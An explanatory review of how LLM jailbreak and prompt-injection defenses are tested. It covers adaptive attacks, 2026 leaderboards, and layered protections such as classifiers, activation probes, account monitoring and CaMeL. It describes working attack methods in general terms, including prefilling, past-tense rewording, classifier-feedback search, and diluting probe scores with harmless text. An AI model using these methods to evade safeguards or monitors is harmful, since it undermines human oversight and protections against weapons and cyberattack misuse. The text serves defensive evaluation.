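Language-model developers usually can't run the last check because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* explains, there is no limit to remove. In early 2025, even attacks without limits often failed unless people put in a lot of manual work. When an attack fails, it is therefore harder for developers to tell whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak. For open-weight models, an embedding-space attack can partly replace the missing check. It breaks ordinary models every time, so a low success rate against a defended model is a reason to check the attack for faults, as happened with circuit breakers.

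### Asking for a good adaptive attack

Requiring an adaptive attack is not enough. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so the paper goes through them one by one to teach readers how to think about designing an attack. This makes a standard harder to enforce, because a reviewer can easily see whether a paper includes an adaptive attack but may have to think of a better one to know whether it was strong enough.

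Data Sentinel shows that the problem persists with language models. Its original paper reported that it detected almost all the attacks tested, which included GCG and some hand-designed adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues later bypassed it in every case.

Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to spend time trying to break their own defenses by hand, since developers often know best where a defense might be weak. They also advise making it as easy as possible for others to attack the defense, by releasing the code and providing a simple way to send it prompts. They stress that no test can prove a defense robust. Researchers can at most show that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

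*Claudini* proposed in 2026 that AI agents should do part of this work. It argues that every new defense should at least withstand an agent that keeps writing and improving attack programs, and that a defense's claims are "not credible" if it can't. It also argues that papers on new attacks should compare their methods with well-tuned versions of earlier ones.

An automated agent can be useful as a minimum test without finding every weakness, though this seems to contradict Tramèr and colleagues, who wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If the agent breaks a defense, the paper's claim is wrong, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the claim is right. The agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined published methods, and they needed the target's gradients, so they could not have attacked a hosted filter in the same way. Their programs also don't look for the kind of persuasive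 writing that people use.

### Making some tests simpler

*Adversarial Alignment*, a 2025 position paper, proposes making some tests less realistic so that their results are easier to trust. Tests for harmful answers need a varied set of requests, a judge, and an attack with an indirect objective, and each can introduce errors.

One proposal is to test a single narrow behaviour, such as whether an attacker can get the model to use slurs. A program can detect slurs much more reliably than harm in general.

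Another way to check whether an attack is strong enough is to train a model to reveal a secret key only when the input contains a hidden trigger. The researchers then know that a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find one must be too weak. This partly replaces a check used for image models, where an attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed.

The paper also calls for public leaderboards and for companies to give researchers access to versions of their models that stay the same for a guaranteed period.

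Simple tests could make researchers overconfident. For example, people found that putting a harmful request in the past tense got it past most leading models of the time, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Simple tests are therefore better for measuring whether attack algorithms are improving than for deciding whether a defense is safe to use.

Some of the advice is also hard to combine with adaptive testing. *Adversarial Alignment* tells reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code or aren't part of an established testing framework. An attack written for a new defense can come with code, but it can't already be in a framework. The paper also calls adaptive attacks crucial, so the sensible reading is that developers should run standard attacks to allow comparisons between papers and adaptive attacks to test the claim that the defense is robust.

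Beyer and colleagues also recommend that researchers compare attacks at equal resources or equal success, report the uncertainty in their results, and measure over-refusal alongside safety. Researchers should use more than one judge and check a sample of the verdicts by hand, such as those on 100 answers. Developers who can't run a full test set should use a fixed subset that others can use too.

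All of this is advice from researchers, and nobody has to follow it unless a conference adopts it or reviewers insist on it. Acceptance by a good conference has been a poor guide to whether a defense works. *Adversarial Alignment* counts more than 50 defenses from top machine-learning venues that later adaptive attacks bypassed. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, published StruQ in 2025 and, in 2026, the study by Nasr and colleagues that broke it.

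### Two defense papers from November 2026

Two recent papers show how much the design of a test limits what it can support. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, present a defense that adjusts a model's activations while it writes an answer. It relies on the model's attention to earlier tokens:

1. At one layer of the network, it measures how widely the model spreads its attention at the end of the prompt. This is the baseline.
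2. As the model writes, it measures the spread again at every token. Large and lasting rises above the baseline increase a signal C, which stays between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies what the layer adds to the most recent activations by 1 − βC, where β is a constant, and never lets this factor fall below −1. A weak signal changes little, while a strong one can reverse the layer's effect.

Dang and colleagues compared TERM with seven other defenses. The table shows the average success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak, with AdaSteer as the best of the other defenses:

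| Model | No defense | AdaSteer | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6% | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.7% | 14.1% | 10.7% |

TERM also refused fewer harmless requests than any other defense on all three models. The tests used the same attack prompts for every defense on a given model, so luck in the choice of prompts can't explain the differences. This is good evidence that TERM handles these prompts better than the alternatives.

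Every defense faced the same GCG strings, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who adapt. The paper describes GCG as a test of robustness to white-box optimization, but the attack can't have optimized those strings separately against TERM. The result shows only whether existing strings still work.

An adaptive attacker would look for prompts that produce a harmful answer while keeping C low. TERM calculates its baseline from the prompt, much of which the attacker writes, so a prompt that spreads the model's attention widely from the start might hide a later rise. The developers can't simply remove the baseline, because doing so raises over-refusal on Llama from 1.4% to 77.8%. It is not known whether such an attack would work, and Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

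The averages also hide some failures. On Qwen3-8B, TERM lowered the average attack success rate only from 33.3% to 31.6%. One method, which rewrites the request and embeds it in an invented scenario, still worked 86% of the time, and an attacker who knew this would use it.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* tested its complete defense, including the final check on the model's answer, against an attacking model that revised its prompts over ten tries. This design can show that the defense fails against a fairly ordinary attacker, as it did on 45.0% of requests with Qwen. That figure is a minimum, because a more capable or patient attacker could do better.

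The researchers also repeated the attack on 100 requests with a different random seed. It broke 48 in each run, but about a quarter of the individual results changed. If the changes were evenly balanced, the attack broke around 60 requests in at least one run. A paper that reports only one run would show neither the changes nor the higher total.

They also reported that the defense made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 250 harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% with Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% with Llama. They had dropped an earlier version that protected the model only when a classifier marked the prompt as risky. The classifier had passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Among other things, Nasr and colleagues ask developers to examine failures this closely.

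This test was adaptive only in the loose sense, because the attacker wasn't told how the defense worked. Judge errors can also skew the comparison between fixed prompts and repeated tries, although the paper says they don't affect its comparisons because the same judge scored every answer. Each extra try is another chance for a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would report a false success on nearly 10% of requests after ten independent tries. For the layered defense on Llama, the attack success rate was only 7.7 percentage points higher with ten tries than with fixed prompts, so checking the successes by hand would have been worthwhile.

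### Should adaptive tests be compulsory?

The most practical objection to larger tests is the computation they require. Beyer and colleagues, who favor them, acknowledge that current attacks can need hundreds of thousands of queries per request and that bigger test sets would shut out smaller research groups. They also point out that smaller tests can require more computation across the field, because when each group picks its own subset of requests, others often have to rerun earlier methods on it to make a fair comparison.

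A basic adaptive test is now cheap. The eight full runs in the layered-defense study took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics processor, with a laptop running the judge. In *Claudini*'s attack on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the agent's 100 practice experiments used about 10¹⁷ operations, or four minutes of computing at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier. Testing one finished method on 40 requests used 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which takes a little over eight hours and costs about $25 at the assumed $3 an hour. The agent's fees are extra, and real programs run less efficiently, but most university groups could afford this.

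A small group can reasonably spend a few days attacking its own defense, but it can't run a contest with 500 people, and it would be unfair to demand one.

Language-model researchers have no standard attack strong enough for a conference to require. Image researchers had PGD, but Nasr and colleagues say their own automated attacks are less reliable than PGD was, and they warn developers not to treat these attacks as a target. If a conference required one particular attack, developers could train against it and still be vulnerable to others, as R2D2 was after training against GCG. It would be better to require developers to explain how their defense is supposed to work, design an attack that targets that mechanism, and show that the attack succeeds without the defense.

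Developers also have little reason to attack their own defenses well, since a successful attack may keep their paper from being published. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool", and asked developers to act purely as attackers once they had finished building a defense. Some developers do attack their own work. SecPO's developers reported a search attack that succeeded 86.7% of the time against SecOPD, their previous defense, although by then they had a better one to offer.

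Outside researchers may not make up for weak testing by a defense's developers. *Adversarial Alignment* predicted in 2025 that few people would have the money or motivation to re-test language-model defenses, as researchers had done for image defenses. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve. That counts against the prediction, but many of these researchers worked at the richest AI companies, so the concern about money still stands. Requiring developers to release a version on which others can easily test attacks may therefore do more good than any other rule, because it makes outside tests cheaper and works even if the developers' own tests were half-hearted.

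Publishing attacks could also help criminals. Nasr and colleagues accept that people could misuse their methods, but think it is more dangerous to let companies rely on defenses that only look robust. *Claudini* argues that its programs pose a limited risk because they need access to a model's weights, and that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them. The successful prompts from the layered-defense study are available only to researchers who ask for them.

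These are good reasons to publish success rates and general methods, but weaker reasons to publish prompts that work on models people are using, especially open-weight models, whose developers can't fix every copy. A standard doesn't have to require publishing those prompts. A paper can describe the kind of attack, its budget and its results, and reviewers can see the prompts in private.

Finally, strict rules might stop good ideas early. Beyer and colleagues observe that other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly despite flawed measurements, and that a small, noisy study can show that an idea has promise. For example, a reviewer who rigidly applied the 2019 checklist could have rejected Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

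The evidence required of a defense paper should depend on what the paper claims. A paper can present a new mechanism, show that it stops seven known attacks and say that nobody has yet tried to defeat it. The TERM paper does roughly this, but its abstract also says that the method "improves jailbreak robustness", which some readers will take to include new attacks. A paper that claims robustness to new attacks should have to test its defense against attacks designed to defeat it.

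### What to look for

A paper that claims its defense resists attackers should contain:

- the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget
- an explanation of why the defense should work, and an attack on the complete system that targets this explanation
- evidence that the attack succeeds without the defense
- the share of requests that at least one attack broke, and how it grows with the number of tries
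- over-refusal and performance on ordinary tasks, for the same version of the model
- verdicts from at least two judges, with some successes and some failures checked by hand
- code and weights, or another simple way for outsiders to attack the defense
- a title and abstract that claim no more than the tests covered

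## Has anything withstood attackers who adapt?

Most of the defenses researchers have re-tested are ways of training a single model. A company that sells access to a model can also add protections around it, such as input and output filters. Some of these combined systems resisted large tests in 2026, but the testers tailored few of their attacks to the system they were testing.

### Four hosted models, the same 1,500 attacks

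In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four commercial models: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. The comparison used requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built the attacks from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of which they adapted from public sources. These techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. The team ran 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced tester had put together by hand. Each combination went through up to three rounds, separately for every model and subject:

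1. It had to work on at least four of eight requests.
2. It had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. It had to work on at least 75% of the full set of 72 requests.

The team used the term "universal jailbreak" for a combination that passed all three rounds, because an attacker could reuse it for most requests on that subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
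|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The hand-built attacks mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones. Across the ten model-subject pairs for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the two kinds of attack had a rank correlation of 0.93. Two weeks earlier, the same attacks had also produced no universal jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

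None of the four models in the table had a universal jailbreak in biology. The judge's errors may be part of the reason. People who checked a sample of its verdicts found that it had missed a third of the harmful biology answers. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge probably misses fewer of the answers that the best attacks produce, since it passed ten biology attacks against the older Grok 4.3.

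### What the prices mean

Each price in the table is the money spent on the random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. These prices imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 attacking Grok and $5,000 attacking Gemini. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as the price of an attack that worked in every subject, but the technical report counts any attack that worked in at least one subject.

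Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. This attacker tries a combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. The expected cost is:

c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (n / W) · r

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the first test, n is the number of combinations, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. The factor r is at least 1 and rises when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other. Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 10% of 1,000 combinations pass the first test, 50 pass both, and r is 2. The attacker needs 17.5 attempts per combination and works through 40 combinations, for a total of $35.

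By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the subject, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore holds for the simple average but not for this estimate.

If no combination passes, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the team instead sets W to 3, the highest value consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding none. This gives "more than $14,200" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is a statistical lower bound, and nobody spent that amount looking for a jailbreak. Testing stopped once all 1,500 combinations had been tried.

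The bound may also be too high. The technical report gives $14,200 both for an attacker who tests every combination on all 103 requests and for one who tries eight requests first. By the formula, if nearly all combinations fail the eight-request test, the second attacker should pay about a thirteenth as much, or roughly $1,100. All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out labour and the cost of replacing suspended accounts.

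### What "held" means

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in the sense that no attack in the pool succeeded on 75% of the requests in any subject. An attack that worked on 53 of the 72 requests would have fallen just short of that threshold, so the models may still have given some harmful answers. Universal jailbreaks may also exist outside the sample. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do, but with 100 million combinations that could still be as many as about 300,000.

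The tests also used only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search for a prompt by repeatedly querying the target, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. The tester who built the 500 attacks by hand did not tailor them to any one model either. FAR.AI warns in its launch post that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

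The comparison is still useful because all four models faced the same attacks, and the difference between none and hundreds of universal jailbreaks is far too large to be luck. FAR.AI has worked with OpenAI on testing GPT-5 (*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*), so it helps that other testers reached similar results. The security company F5 runs a separate index, and its *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026) also puts Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

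### Tests with people who adapt

The security startup Gray Swan runs public contests in which contestants, using pseudonyms, attack models and can change their approach after each reply. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the November 2026 contest covered 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

A model that people break about once in 300 tries has not strictly withstood adaptive attackers, but it is much harder to break than the weakest model.

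Gray Swan also keeps separate benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons. The chance of a single attack succeeding was 1.4% and 2.9%, respectively, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

### Did somebody break Claude Fable 5?

Two reports from June 2026 seem to contradict FAR.AI's result. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* covers a jailbreak claim that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, made soon after the model's release on June 9. Anthropic replied that the published examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems.

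The second report, from researchers at Amazon, had larger consequences. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites sources who said Amazon had accessed capabilities that threatened national security. The US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

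In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the bypass worked but disputes its severity. It found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check. If the comparison is right, the Amazon team got past a safeguard but gained little that an attacker could not get from other models.

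Amazon's finding and FAR.AI's are compatible. Amazon showed that one kind of borderline request got through, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that work on most requests on a subject. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had strengthened its filters in response to Amazon's report.

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed grading four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a scale of this kind. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the standard ratings for software vulnerabilities.

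### Refusals that disappear under attack

FAR.AI's tests of two Chinese open-weight models show that a model can refuse nearly all direct harmful requests and still be easy to attack. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. It complied with up to 99.4% under a prefilling attack that reused the same short text every time.

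*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) had reported a similar gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. The model refused every direct request, but three attacks each succeeded on at least 98% of requests in every subject. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of a person's time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so there was almost no jailbreak tax.

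The attackers needed to adapt very little. One of the three attacks was a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, and it worked unchanged on the new one.

The DeepSeek tests went through the company's own hosted service, so hosting a model does not protect anyone unless the developer uses it to add protections.

### What surrounds the resistant models

Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on several layers of protection, which Anthropic and OpenAI began deploying in 2025. If each layer catches different attacks, an attacker needs a single prompt that gets past all of them.

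**Classifiers** are separate models that check a language model's inputs and outputs. The twelve-defense study broke four published filters, so a classifier is not a solution by itself. There is stronger evidence for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that people spent over 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak. This adaptive test was much larger than those in most defense papers. But that version blocked too many harmless requests, and when Anthropic opened an improved one to the public in February 2025, a participant found a universal jailbreak within days.

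Automated attacks followed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the methods that FAR.AI left out. The method's only feedback is whether the classifier blocked each attempt, yet it produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

**Probes** are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe probes they developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that ordinary probes often failed on long prompts. For example, if 50 words in a 10,000-word prompt each score 10 for danger and the rest score 0, a probe that averages the scores gives the prompt only 0.05. One of their new probes uses the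 highest scores instead, so adding harmless text doesn't lower the result.

They also combined a probe with a language model:

- If the probe's score is low, the system lets the request through.
- If the score is high, the system blocks it.
- If the score is in between, a language model decides.

The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". Google has used such probes in Gemini, and FAR.AI still found universal cyber jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This does not prove the probes failed, because they may not have covered the interface FAR.AI tested. But a developer can evidently have one of the recommended layers and still do badly.

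**Account monitoring** looks for patterns across many requests. A person searching for a jailbreak usually triggers the filters many times first, and the boundary-point attack always does because it relies on feedback from blocked requests. By suspending such accounts, a provider can stop a search that no single-message filter would catch, although an attacker can spread the search over several accounts. Anthropic lists misuse-pattern analysis among Fable 5's defenses but doesn't report how many attackers it stops.

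**Rapid patching** shortens the time each successful attack keeps working. Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks of Amazon's report and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. By contrast, a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the next. Anthropic's figure is a static result for a single known technique, however, and the new classifier also flags more harmless programming requests.

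### How much credit does safety training deserve?

FAR.AI tested complete systems, so its results cannot separate the effect of the model's own refusals from that of the layers around it. The layers probably account for much of the resistance. Claude Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic released only to a small group of trusted partners. The company evidently did not think that model's training was enough for a public release. Kimi and DeepSeek, which had to rely mainly on their training, refused nearly all direct requests but failed under attack.

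But safety training may also contribute. Timm and colleagues recommend deliberative alignment alongside filters and probes.

Testing the same model with its outer layers on and then off would answer the question. This is feasible. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes have already measured the hacking skills of US models with those safeguards switched off. Until somebody publishes such a comparison for jailbreaks, the July results support a claim about Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems as a whole, but not that any form of safety training withstands adaptive attack by itself.

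### Limiting what an agent can do

For prompt injection, developers have another option, which is to assume that the attack will fool the model and limit the damage. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides an agent's work between two language models:

1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
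2. The second model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts the information that the program needs. It cannot use any tools.
3. An ordinary program runs the plan and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, it checks fixed rules about what information may go where.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to the address in a colleague's last email. An injection in that email cannot add a step that deletes files, because the plan already exists when the second model reads the email. The injection could still supply a false address, but the system records that the address came from an untrusted source, so a rule can block the message or require the user's confirmation.

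This protection does not depend on recognizing an attack, so cleverer wording does not help the attacker break the rules. Unlike a low attack success rate, the guarantee covers injections that nobody has thought of yet, provided the rules are right and the software has no bugs.

CaMeL's drawbacks are moderate. On AgentDojo, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Someone also has to write the rules, and users who see too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them. Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds are harder to plan in advance.

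CaMeL's guarantee covers only actions and the flow of information. An injection can still make the second model write a misleading summary, like the attacks on MELON that worked through the agent's written response. CaMeL also does not defend against jailbreaks, because there the user is the attacker and the system carries out the user's plan.

### Larger efforts and released weights

Apart from designs like CaMeL, the defenses that have held so far have withstood only a particular amount of effort, and a later attack may succeed, as one did against Constitutional Classifiers. SecPO, the trained defense with the best results against prompt injection, has faced only attacks that its own developers ran. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and aims to find serious jailbreaks before criminals do.

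An attacker can also switch to a model with weaker defenses. FAR.AI's results suggest that someone refused by Claude Fable 5 could get similar help from Grok 4.5 for a small sum, at least outside biology.

Filters, account monitoring and patches stay on the provider's computers, so a downloaded model has only the protection its training gave it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model. This may leave the model with less hacking knowledge to reveal, even though a few lines of text are enough to stop it from refusing.
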